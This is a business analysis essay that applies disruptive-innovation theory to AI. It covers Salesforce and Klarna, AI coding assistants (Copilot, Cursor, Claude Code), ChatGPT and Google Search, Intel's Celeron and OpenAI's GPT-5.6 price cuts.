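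Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors in August 2024 that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce, and many people concluded that AI had replaced it. In March 2025 he explained that Klarna had gathered data from many separate products into its own system, and that staff had used an AI coding tool to build new screens for it quickly, rather than replacing the software with a language model. He doubted that most companies would follow. Klarna has a large engineering team, which most of Salesforce's customers lack.

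The saving on a subscription is easy to count, while the cost of upkeep is easy to miss because it falls on engineers who also do other work. Suppose a company pays $30,000 a year for a product and can have an AI-written replacement for $10,000. Someone then has to fix faults, apply security updates and change the tool when the systems around it change. If this takes 15 percent of the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, it comes to $22,500. Hosting costs another $2,000. The company saves $5,500 a year and recovers the cost of building the tool in a little under two years:

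years to recover the cost = cost of building / (subscription − upkeep − running costs)

If the code were free, the company would save $10,000 once. If upkeep took 25 percent of the engineer's time, it would cost $37,500 a year, and the replacement would lose money even if the code were free. Cheaper code therefore matters less than cheaper upkeep. AI agents can do some of the upkeep too, but someone still has to notice when the tool is wrong.

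A software vendor spreads these costs across its customers. A vendor with 1,000 customers fixes a fault once for all of them, while 1,000 companies with their own tools would each have to find and fix it. For the same reason, custom software doesn't move upmarket the way Christensen described. A minimill used what it had learned from one product to enter the market for the next, but improvements to one company's private tool don't reach anyone else. The AI model that writes the tools does improve for everybody, so the range of products a customer could replace may still widen every year.

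The essay's second argument opposes the first. Language models need a lot of computing and may offer more of it than a task requires, which leaves them open to competition from simpler models or ordinary software. The essay does not settle which argument will prove right, but the two apply to different costs. A customer pays only once for a model to write a program, which then runs as cheaply as any other, but pays for every request if the finished tool calls a model each time.

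If the replacement in the example handles 200,000 requests a year and sends each one to a model for $0.05, the model calls add $10,000 a year and turn the $5,500 saving into a $4,500 loss. If ordinary code handles the routine 80 percent of requests, the model costs $2,000 and the company saves $3,500 a year. The cheapest design uses an expensive model to write the program and calls that model as little as possible afterwards. AI companies may therefore sell the fewest tokens to the customers who benefit most from cheap custom software.

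In *How AI Applications Earn Their Premium*, Erten (2026), also of Andreessen Horowitz, argues that an application is vulnerable when a customer can reproduce its main output with a general-purpose model and little ongoing effort. Erten advises software companies to build and charge for what is harder to copy, such as expert knowledge of a field, links to a customer's other systems, and reliability. By this rule, Chegg was badly exposed because its main output was answers, which students could get from a general-purpose model with no upkeep. Salesforce is less exposed because its customers would have to move years of records and maintain the replacement. Andreessen Horowitz profits if the companies it has invested in can charge more, but Erten's rule also implies that cheap AI makes parts of their products easier to replace.

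### The fall in software shares

Investors reacted long before the effects reached most companies' revenue. In the year to August 2026, software companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. Commentators called this the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's term for subscription software. Fears peaked early in 2026, when pessimists expected AI to make much of the industry obsolete. According to Henriques and his co-authors, the pessimists later made the milder prediction that software companies would pay more to win customers and have less power over prices.

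Henriques and his co-authors call the sell-off a misguided panic, at least for Salesforce, Booking Holdings and IBM. Salesforce's shares were down about 20 percent for the year and 40 percent from their high. They argue that language models are becoming interchangeable and cheap while the data they need is not, and that Salesforce holds that data for most large companies. An agent trying to close a sale has to look up the customer and store the contract somewhere. They accept that many other software companies look vulnerable.

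The argument about data is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the commentary draws. If customers continue to keep their records in Salesforce, the company will survive. Whether it keeps its present revenue depends on what it can charge when other companies' agents read and write those records and fewer people log in. An indispensable database may still earn less than software that every salesperson uses all day. The growth of Agentforce is better evidence, though most of the figures in the commentary come from Salesforce.

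Revenue figures have so far fit the optimists' view better than the pessimists'. Excluding Informatica, Salesforce grew about as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. European Internet Ventures, an investor, analyzed ten companies it considers exposed to generative AI. EconoTimes' *10 Firms in EIV's AI Risk Analysis Lose $206 Billion* (2026) reports that they lost $206 billion in combined market value while their combined revenue rose 47 percent through fiscal 2025. But those revenue figures don't cover most of 2026, and long contracts would delay any decline.

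A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall a long way before anything happens to sales. A simple formula for a company whose profit grows steadily is

value = next year's profit / (return investors require − growth rate)

Suppose a company will earn $1 billion next year and investors require a 10 percent return.

| Growth investors expect | Return they require | Value | Change |
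|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | $25 billion | |
| 4% | 10% | $16.7 billion | −33% |
| 6% | 11% | $20 billion | −20% |

In the second row, the company's value has fallen by a third, though investors still expect it to grow every year. In the third row, their view of the company is unchanged, but they are less willing to hold risky shares. Either cause could produce a fall of 20 percent, like that of Salesforce by August. A lower share price therefore shows that investors expect less from the company or demand a higher return. It doesn't show whether an entrant is taking customers, or which one.

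Share prices can still give an early warning. On May 2, 2023, Chegg lost nearly half its market value after Rosensweig said that ChatGPT was hurting sign-ups. Its revenue fell by only about 7 percent that year, and the worst losses came two years later. Investors were right about Chegg, but nobody could have proved it from the accounts at the time, and nobody can prove them right about Salesforce from its accounts now.

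Salesforce's shares fell again after its December results. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the fall to the company's forecast that revenue would grow by 8 to 10 percent in the next quarter, after 13 percent in the last one. Most of that slowdown comes from Salesforce's purchase of Informatica in November 2025, not from AI. The next quarter's comparison includes Informatica in both years, and the rest of the company was already growing at close to 8 to 10 percent.

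Earnings per share are also a poor guide. Salesforce's rose 13 percent while its net income fell 2.5 percent, because the number of shares had dropped by about 14 percent. The number of paid seats and the average price per seat would settle the matter, but Salesforce publishes neither, so the best available sign is the contracts due in more than a year. If those shrink through 2027 while agent usage keeps rising, customers are probably replacing seats faster than Salesforce can sell them agents.

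## AI entrants that began with the better product

Chatbots took Chegg's customers with a free but less reliable product, as Christensen's theory would predict. In programming tools, the newcomers charged more than the incumbent and competed on quality. Christensen and his co-authors discussed this kind of entrant in 2015, when they explained why Uber was not disruptive.

### Why Uber did not qualify

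Uber, founded in 2009, lets people order a car ride from their phones. Christensen and colleagues accepted that it was transforming the American taxi business, but they found neither a low-end nor a new-market foothold. A low-end foothold would have required taxi companies to make cabs more plentiful, easier to use and cleaner than many customers needed. A new-market foothold would have required Uber to start with people who didn't hire cars. Uber instead launched in San Francisco, which they considered well served by taxis, and most of its customers already hired rides. It won ordinary passengers before it reached people who rarely took taxis, which is the reverse of the order a disruptive entrant follows.

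Uber's service was also no worse than a taxi. Passengers could book with a few taps, pay without cash and rate the driver, usually for the same price or less. This was an improvement for existing taxi customers, which makes Uber's service a sustaining innovation. Taxi companies reacted as the theory predicts when a rival goes after their main customers, introducing their own hailing apps and challenging some of Uber's services in court.

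According to the theory, an incumbent attacked by an entrant with a better product will either buy the entrant or improve its own product enough to win. Only 6 percent of the entrants that tried this sustaining strategy in disk drives succeeded. Christensen and colleagues therefore called Uber an outlier and attributed its success largely to regulation. Many cities control taxi fares and the number of cabs, so taxi companies had rarely innovated. Drivers who wanted something better could only switch to Uber.

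This explanation is plausible, but it came after Uber had succeeded, and they admitted they had no general way to account for such exceptions. The explanation also weakens their claim about the foothold, because a city that limits the number of cabs will probably leave some people without one, and those people are the non-buyers that a new-market foothold requires.

Whether an entrant is disruptive also depends on the incumbent. Christensen and colleagues thought Uber could be disruptive to limousine companies, because its UberSELECT service was cheaper than a limousine but did not take advance bookings. They applied the same reasoning to Tesla, which sold cars for $70,000 or more to customers whom established carmakers also wanted. They predicted that either a much larger company would buy Tesla or Tesla would face a long, hard battle for market significance. By 2020 Tesla was the world's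 most valuable carmaker, which fits the prediction only because they had not ruled out Tesla winning that battle.

### Three coding assistants

Coding assistants are AI tools that write and change software. The incumbent is GitHub, a Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, and its assistant, Copilot, was the first to sell widely. The startup Anysphere then built its own editor, Cursor, from the code Microsoft publishes for Visual Studio Code, its free and very widely used code editor, so programmers could switch without learning a new program. Anthropic's Claude Code began as an agent that runs in the terminal, a window where programmers type commands.

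| | Copilot | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | June 2022 | 2023 | February 2025 (preview), May 2025 (general release) |
| First price for an individual | $10 a month | $20 a month | Charged by the token |
| Range of monthly plans at the end of 2025 | Free to $39 | Free to $200 | $20 to $200 |

Early versions of Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Cursor could draw on a whole project and change several files at once. Claude Code could take on a complete task, edit the files, run the tests and try again when they failed.

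A programmer's time costs so much that these differences easily outweighed the price. If an employer spends $150,000 a year on a programmer who works 2,000 hours, each hour costs $75. At that rate, Cursor's extra $10 a month pays for itself if Cursor saves eight more minutes a month than Copilot. A $200 monthly plan pays for itself if it saves two hours and 40 minutes a month. GitHub had the cheapest paid plan throughout, and cutting its price further could not have kept many of these customers.

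Cursor and Claude Code therefore fail most of the four-part test. They sold first to professional programmers, many of whom could already use Copilot, so they had no foothold in a neglected part of the market. Their products were not worse at first, although some programmers may have considered working in a terminal a step backwards. They started with mainstream customers and charged more, so they didn't move towards those customers while staying cheaper.

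GitHub also tried to defend its position. In October 2024 it let Copilot users choose models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. It added a free version that December and an agent that could work across several files in February 2025. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying Copilot subscribers, 75 percent more than a year earlier.

Copilot still lost its lead. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports estimates from Menlo Ventures' survey and market analysis. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the growth rates in those estimates.

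| Company spending on AI coding tools | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex | about $1 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Independent companies, including Cursor | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Whole market | about $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion |

The first two rows add up to the whole market, apart from rounding, so the estimates seem to leave Copilot out. Microsoft's figure of 4.7 million subscribers allows a rough bound on Copilot's size. If they had all paid $39 a month, they would have spent $2.2 billion a year, not counting charges for extra use. At $10 a month, the total would have been about $560 million. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of Menlo's estimate for Claude Code and Codex. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, but its estimate would have to be too high by a factor of ten for Copilot to match them.

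Microsoft offsets some of its loss when a customer leaves Copilot for an OpenAI or Anthropic tool, because it holds a large stake in OpenAI and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

### How Cursor lost its lead

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, but Cursor's success was short-lived. Menlo estimates that independent companies' share of spending on coding tools fell from nearly 80 percent in 2025 to 30 percent in 2026, even though their revenue almost tripled. The companies that overtook them make their own models.

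Cursor rented most of its models from the companies it competed with, so the prices it paid covered their profit margins as well as their costs. If a programmer on a $200 monthly plan uses tokens with a list price of $300, Anthropic spends $45 to serve them at its 85 percent gross margin and keeps $155, while a tool builder that pays the list price loses $100. The tool builder can limit usage, raise its price or train its own model.

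*Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that large customers responded to Cursor's price increases by moving to Claude Code. In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with the model developer xAI, agreed to buy Cursor, days after raising $75 billion in its stock market debut (CBS News, 2026, *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*). The purchase took effect on August 14 and was paid entirely in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor said in a statement that SpaceX's computing power would let it build "stronger models that are also more economical to run" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*).

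Rojas attributes the leaders' position to habit, because a team that has built its tests and reviews around one assistant finds it difficult to switch. But Cursor's group went from most of the market to less than a third in a year, which is hard to reconcile with strong habits. Most of the spending in 2026 was new, though, so many teams may have kept Cursor and spent their additional money on Claude Code.

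Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is more optimistic about startups staying independent. *What it takes to win for AI startups* quotes its argument that each startup sold to a large AI lab makes the remaining ones stronger. Cognition bought what was left of its rival Windsurf after Windsurf's founders went to Google, and it reports that use of Devin by large customers was growing by almost 50 percent a month. Cognition has an obvious interest in this argument. Independent companies as a group grew 2.9-fold in a market that grew 7.7-fold, so if the remaining startups did get stronger, it was not enough to keep their market share.

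Menlo's independent group also includes Lovable, whose customers describe an application in ordinary language and receive a working version. Many of them could not write software or pay someone to write it. Lovable therefore has the new-market foothold that Cursor lacked, and it might eventually threaten incumbents that build simple applications for clients.

### ChatGPT and its possible incumbents

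OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was free, it often stated false things confidently, and most of its first users had never paid for anything similar. This looks like a new-market foothold, but whether it is one depends on the incumbent.

| Incumbent | Did ChatGPT start in a foothold? | Was it worse at first? | Was it cheaper? | Did the incumbent give ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Yes, both kinds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
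| Private tutors | Yes, among students who could not afford one | Yes | Yes | No single incumbent to observe |
| Google Search | Doubtful, since search was already free and easy | Yes, for facts | No, both were free | No, Google responded with its own AI products |

In *What does Disruptive Innovation Theory have to say about AI?*, written for the Christensen Institute, Horn (2024) names tutoring and Chegg as the obvious products that ChatGPT might disrupt. Horn also considers Google the most exposed large technology company, because a chatbot might steadily improve while Google remains unable to earn money from it. That would hurt Google even though its users would save no money by switching, since advertisers pay for search.

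ChatGPT lacked the cost advantage that disruptive entrants usually have. Minimills could make rebar for less than integrated mills, but a chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters in early 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. To compete with Google, OpenAI therefore had to rely on people preferring its answers and on investors covering the extra cost. The cost of producing an answer of a given quality has since fallen steeply, but it has fallen for Google too.

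In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, Ojomo (2025), also of the Christensen Institute, puts ChatGPT on the same path as transistor radios, minimills and Netflix. People first use such tools for narrow tasks that many organisations consider inessential, and Ojomo expects the tools to improve until they change how companies do their main work. Ojomo identifies a plausible foothold but no particular incumbent, and also places Gemini, Google's own chatbot, on this path. Another company whose product Gemini displaces would have little reason to ignore a competitor of Google's size, and if Gemini displaces Google Search, Google will have disrupted itself.

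### Whether AI favours incumbents

Horn argues that a technology can be disruptive only relative to a competitor, and only through a business model. Horn's criteria are close to the four-part test, except that the last is whether the incumbent has a motive to ignore the entrant, rather than whether it retreated. By these criteria, Horn judged in 2024 that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were mostly using AI to improve what they already sold.

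Others reject the theory for AI altogether, because incumbents have not ignored the new technology. In Smart Bear's *AI startups require new strategies* (2024), the software entrepreneur Jason Cohen argues that startups depend on incumbents dismissing a new product as cheap and bad. With AI, he writes, incumbents feared becoming irrelevant, and their shareholders demanded that they invest. Startups and incumbents could also rent the same models, while incumbents had more customers and data. The investor Tomasz Tunguz's *When AI Favors the Incumbents* (2023) made a similar case, pointing out that Microsoft could sell AI features to Office's 350 million paid users. Lightspeed's *Startups v. Incumbents* (2023) warned founders that an incumbent's distribution would probably kill a startup that competed head to head.

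Tunguz, Lightspeed and Manu Kumar invest in startups, so they had little reason to exaggerate the incumbents' advantage. Kumar argues on the Demo Day Podcast that the winners of the AI wave will be companies that already control distribution and customers. Tunguz and Cohen both gave Copilot as an example of that advantage, Cohen because GitHub could train it on an enormous store of code, including programmers' explanations of their changes. But two entrants passed Copilot within about two years.

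GitHub's data helped less than Cohen expected, partly because much of it was public. *When model providers eat everything*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, gives another reason, which is that agents improve most through feedback from real work, so old records matter less. This favours whichever company's agent has the most active users, and that company could be an incumbent. The argument suits startups, which Foundation Capital invests in.

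Tunguz thought startups could still win if they found new ways of reaching customers as well as new uses for the technology. Cursor did something close to this, since programmers could adopt it themselves and their employers often paid later. Menlo Ventures found that Lovable and other fast-growing startups took the same route, turning informal use by engineers and product managers into company contracts.

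People who build AI startups tend to argue the opposite case more strongly. Jones, who was building an agent that investigates software failures, argues that an incumbent's product has to work for a huge variety of customers from the start, which makes testing very expensive. A startup can release an agent that works for a few customers, use it every day and correct its mistakes within hours. Jones also thinks large teams are bad at building such tools, and cites Cursor, which reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with fewer than 20 people.

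Jones's argument only partly explains Copilot's decline. GitHub did not wait for the technology to mature, since Copilot went on sale before Cursor existed. The speed of later improvement fits the argument better, although Claude Code and Codex came from companies with thousands of employees. Jones expected startups to have unusually good opportunities for two or three years, after which the successful ones would be bought or become incumbents. Cursor has followed that forecast so far.

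Menlo Ventures (2025) reports that startups took 63 percent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Menlo left out AI features built into existing software, which is how many incumbents sell AI. Adobe, for example, added AI to its main product and raised the price. If such features brought in just over a quarter as much revenue as everything Menlo counted, startups would have had less than half of the total.

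Startups also have fewer advantages outside programming. *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes them as under pressure from the AI labs, which are adding applications, and from software companies that hold customers' records.

### What remains of the 6 percent

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor seem to contradict the prediction that entrants with a better product usually lose. The disk drive figure behind that prediction is narrower than the 2015 article suggests. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen counted an entrant as a success if its yearly revenue ever reached $100 million. Three of the 51 firms that entered an established market (6 percent) did so, compared with 37 percent of firms that entered a market less than two years old. These figures therefore compare entrants by the age of their market, not the quality of their product.

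Cursor entered about a year after Copilot went on sale, so by that measure it belongs in the second group, which makes its success much less surprising. It still counts as a success after its sale to SpaceX, because Christensen counted firms that reached $100 million even if they later left the industry. Claude Code arrived more than two and a half years after Copilot, so it fits the first group better, unless one treats agents as a separate market that had just begun.

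A few successes are consistent with a 6 percent success rate. If 50 companies entered with better coding assistants and each had a 6 percent chance, three would succeed on average. Nobody has published a count of all the coding startups, including those that closed, so their success rate is unknown.

Christensen and colleagues also limited the prediction to entrants that try to build a stand-alone business. Claude Code and Codex, which took most of the market, belong to companies that could spend billions of dollars on models. Cursor, the leading stand-alone entrant, was sold. The prediction that an incumbent will beat or buy such an entrant still fits poorly, because GitHub did neither and the buyer was new to coding tools. Regulation might explain why Uber was an exception, but it can't explain this one, since any programmer was free to choose another tool.

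A GitHub manager who applied the four-part test to Cursor in 2023 would have correctly classified it as a sustaining entrant. Under the theory, the right response was to improve GitHub's product for its best customers. GitHub did that but lost its lead because its rivals improved their products faster.

The leaders may now face cheaper competitors. Constantin reports that some firms are replacing both Cursor and Claude Code with open-source harnesses, the programs that select which files a model sees and run the commands it writes. The largest reported saving was 97 percent. Many of these harnesses can use a cheap open-weight model, which makes Anthropic the incumbent in this case.

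## How incumbents have answered

Incumbents can improve their main product, as GitHub did, or add AI to it and charge more. They can also replace it with a new product of their own, sell a cheap tier, or give the new business to a separate unit. Some buy the entrant or release their own open-weight models.

### Intel's cheap processor

Business schools often teach that a cheap tier is a mistake. Branding Strategy Insider's *One Fighter Brand Strategy That Just Might Work* gives the standard view that such "fighter brands" almost always fail because of cannibalization. Intel's Celeron, a cheap processor launched in April 1998, is a well-known exception, and Christensen had a part in it.

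Andy Grove, then Intel's chairman, told a meeting of management scholars that Intel had long ignored the cheapest personal computers because they were always slow, short of features and unsuccessful (Grove, 1998, *Keynote Transcript*). He called them Segment Zero because they fell off the bottom of Intel's map of the market. Their share of desktop computers sold in American shops had grown from 5 percent or less to 20 percent. But American shops sold only about 10 percent of the world's volume, so that 20 percent share amounted to some 2 percent of worldwide sales. Intel's managers could also put the growth down to a temporary glut of memory chips.

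Christensen gave a seminar at Intel and described how the integrated steel mills had given up rebar. "Rebar" became a slogan among those who had heard him. Intel began by cutting the prices of its ordinary processors, which Grove described as "charging for plates at rebar prices" and did not expect to last. The cuts also reduced the time a new processor took to move from the top of Intel's range to the bottom from about three years to 12 to 18 months. Cheap computers therefore no longer had badly outdated chips and were good enough for more people.

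Intel meant Celeron to earn a better return at those prices. Gwennap (1998) explains in *Intel Aims Low With Celeron* that Intel took its main processor, the Pentium II, and removed the plastic case and the extra memory chips that made it fast. This saved about $17, or 20 percent of the manufacturing cost. Intel gave the cheap chip a new name to keep it from damaging the Pentium II's reputation.

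Intel's first Celeron was too weak. Gwennap's sources expected it to run business programs no faster than an older Pentium with a lower clock speed. By November 1998, Intel had only 32 percent of the American market for computers under $1,000, according to *Intel Gets Aggressive With Celeron* (Gwennap, 1999). Its share of the whole market fell from 86 percent in 1997 to 79 percent in 1998.

In the first days of 1999, Intel cut the list price of one Celeron from $138 to $71 and introduced a much faster one for $158, when a Pentium II with the same clock speed cost $353. Gwennap estimated that if 10 percent of Intel's sales moved from the Pentium II to Celeron, the company would lose more than $1 billion in revenue and 15 percent of its profits. Intel was betting that business customers, who bought two-thirds of all PCs, would keep paying for the better-known name. It also limited how fast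 Celeron could exchange data with the rest of the computer. Slater (2000), in *PC Processor Competition Consolidates*, adds that Celeron could always have run faster, but Intel had held it back to distinguish it from the Pentium II.

The figures below come from Slater and from Microprocessor Report's *Intel Price War Causes Casualties* (1999).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's share of PC processors | 75% (end of 1998) | 81% (mid-1999) |
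| Intel's share in American shops | under 35% (early 1999) | over 60% (August 1999) |
| AMD's average processor price | $89 (end of 1998) | $67 (early 1999) |
| Intel's average processor price | $225 (first quarter of 1999) | $217 (second quarter of 1999) |

Intel's smaller rivals suffered most. National Semiconductor sold its Cyrix processor business, two other makers of cheap processors gave up, and AMD lost $173 million in one quarter and had more than 2.3 million chips it couldn't sell. Celeron was not the only reason Intel gained share, because most of the gain came from former customers of IBM, which had left the business when a licence ended.

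The price war also cost Intel money. Its revenue fell by 5 percent between the first and second quarters of 1999, and Microprocessor Report doubted that the extra share was worth it. Intel could afford the campaign because Celeron supplied only 10 percent of its processor revenue and less than 5 percent of its profits. Until the spring, growing sales of Xeon, an expensive server processor, had also made up for the lower prices.

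Price cuts at the top of the market would also have cost Intel more than its challenger. In 1999 AMD was about to release Athlon, a fast processor aimed at Intel's best customers. A $50 price cut would have cost AMD less than $100 million, because it expected to sell only one or two million Athlons that half-year, but it would have cost Intel about $1.5 billion on 30 million chips. Microprocessor Report advised Intel to ignore Athlon for the time being.

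By January 2000 Athlon ran about as fast as Intel's best processors, and computers that used it sold for $1,000 to well over $2,000. Celeron had defended the bottom of the market but hadn't stopped AMD from moving up. Low prices at the bottom gave AMD more reason to leave, just as the minimills had more reason to leave rebar once its price fell. But AMD was designing Athlon before the price war, so Celeron didn't cause the move.

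IMD's later article *Happy 50th birthday Intel, you look a lot like the next Kodak* makes Celeron sound like a bigger success, reporting that it captured 35 percent of the market within a year. Celeron brought in 10 percent of Intel's processor revenue, so that figure must either count chips instead of dollars or cover just part of the market. The article also notes that Intel later missed smartphones, where more than 95 percent of devices use chips based on designs from the British company ARM. These often sold for about $10, compared with about $100 for an Intel processor. Intel had sold Celeron to PC makers who were already its customers, whereas phone makers were new customers who wanted a chip that used little power.

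### OpenAI's price cuts

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes. Sol is the most capable, Terra is the middle version and Luna is the cheapest. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced lower prices for Terra and Luna on July 30. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) reported a cut to Sol three weeks later. The prices are per million tokens, first for text the model reads and then for text it writes:

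| Model | At launch | From July 30 | From August 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $2 / $12 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

Price cuts often come months after a model's launch, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that OpenAI had waited three weeks. The article also noted that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

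OpenAI gave a different reason, saying its models had become cheaper to run. It reported that rewriting low-level software had cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 percent and that further experiments had made text generation over 15 percent more efficient. Together these would lower costs by about 30 percent, far less than Luna's 80 percent price cut. OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, so Luna may have been much cheaper to run than its launch price suggested. If not, OpenAI accepted a lower margin.

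The cut hurt other incumbents as well as Chinese developers. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Luna's price for input text had been the same as that of Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, and was now a fifth of it. Luna was also cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison moved a demonstration site from Google's model to Luna.

### What the discount data show

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* measured how customers responded to price cuts on OpenAI's two smaller models, Luna and Terra. Both were half price on OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14, on top of the list price cuts of July 30. Together, the reductions made Luna 90 percent cheaper than at launch and Terra 60 percent cheaper. Average daily use rose to 13.8 times its level in the preceding weeks for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra. Use of Sol, which was still at full price, rose by 11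 percent.

These multiples are large partly because Luna and Terra started from a small base. Before the discount, they had been on sale for less than three weeks and together handled 0.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Their share rose to 7.8 percent.

The title of OpenRouter's analysis refers to the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total consumption of the underlying resource rises. Higher use doesn't mean higher profit, though. Suppose a customer's monthly use of Luna cost $100 at the launch price. At 13.8 times the use and a tenth of the price, the customer would pay $138. Whether OpenAI gains depends on what that original month of use costs it to provide:

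| Cost of providing the original amount | Profit at the launch price | Profit at 13.8 times the use, 90% off | Profit at 13.8 times the use, 80% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $98 | $110 | $248 |
| $5 | $95 | $69 | $207 |
| $10 | $90 | $0 | $138 |
| $15 | $85 | −$69 | $69 |

With the full discount, OpenAI earned more than before only if its costs were below about 3 percent of the launch price. At the new list price, without OpenRouter's extra discount, that limit was 14 percent. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of running Luna, so outsiders can't tell which row applies.

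Demand held up when the extra discount ended. Over the next six days, daily use of Terra and Luna was 38 percent higher than during the discount, although only 32 percent of the customers who had tried them were still using them. The customers who stayed must have been much heavier users than the rest. Six days is a short period, and Sol's price was halved during it, which may have brought in new customers who also used the smaller models.

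OpenRouter concluded that customers had mostly come from other companies, because about three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's competitors. But relative to their size, OpenAI's other models lost about five times as much share as competitors did. They fell by 1.9 points from 6.4 percent, a loss of about 30 percent, while competitors fell by 5.3 points from about 93 percent, a loss of about 6 percent.

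Sol's use still grew, from 71 billion tokens a day to 79 billion, but use of a new model would normally be climbing, and the cheap models may have slowed its growth. OpenRouter reports that use of OpenAI's older models fell slightly in absolute terms. This makes sense given the results OpenAI published for a test of finding obscure facts on the web. GPT-5.5, the company's best model three months earlier, scored 84.4 percent at a cost of $33.27, while Luna scored 84.0 percent for $1.33, even at its launch price.

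OpenAI suggested that programmers split their work, using Sol to plan a change and Luna to write and test it. Intel's customers couldn't do this with Celeron, because a PC buyer had to choose one processor.

### Whether the cuts paid off

Roytburg reports that OpenAI's average price among Ramp's customers had fallen to 48 cents per million tokens by September, compared with 90 cents for Anthropic. After a 38 percent price fall, a company must sell 61 percent more tokens to earn the same revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company's revenue from business customers grew 32 percent between June and July, before most of the price cuts. She would like to charge business customers only for completed work instead of by the token.

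OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), but then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, roughly 20 percent below the company's target. These figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI would not explain how it calculates them. The sources mainly attributed the stall to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, so it is weak evidence of the price cuts' effect. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. In December, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company wanted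 its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users, a goal that deep price cuts work against.

Developers were also raising prices at the top of the market. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5, and the price of Google's best model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations. Tunguz expects every large lab to need a model in each of three price tiers, because customers increasingly use software that sends each request to the cheapest suitable model. Intel was in a similar position in early 1999, when Xeon's growth made up for Celeron's low prices.

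Unlike Intel, OpenAI soon cut the price of its best model too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described the new price as promotional and guaranteed it only until November 21. The surveys by Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the promotional label made the cut easier to reverse.

### Google and its own search page

Google had more to lose than OpenAI from replacing its own product. In 2022 search advertising brought in $162.5 billion, or 57 percent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

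Google hesitated both before and after ChatGPT. In 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but did not release it to the public. Two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. CNBC reported that in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation more than a startup's. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's first chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

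Google brought AI into search itself in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when it launched AI Overviews for American users. These are written summaries above the usual links, and some early ones were absurd, including advice to put glue on pizza. In May 2025, 30 months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, to everyone in the United States.

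AI answers threatened Google's ad revenue because people who get an answer have less reason to click an ad. But most searches earn Google nothing. A search for the boiling point of water shows no ads, while a search for car insurance shows several. Suppose that 20 searches in 100 carry ads and earn 50 cents each, for a total of $10, and that an AI answer costs 2 cents. Adding answers to the other 80 searches costs $1.60. If answers on the 20 searches with ads cut ad clicks in half, Google would also lose $5 in ad revenue. It could therefore start with the searches that earned nothing and learn how to place ads in the answers before it changed the rest. In 2025 Alphabet told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as those without.

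Alphabet's annual results show no damage to search revenue through 2025:

| Year | Search revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $162.5 billion | 9% |
| 2023 | $175.0 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $198.1 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | $224.5 billion | 13% |

Google's growth was faster in the two years when it added AI answers than in the two years before. Strong demand for advertising may explain much of that, so the figures don't show that AI helped, but they are evidence against the fear that AI answers would quickly destroy the business.

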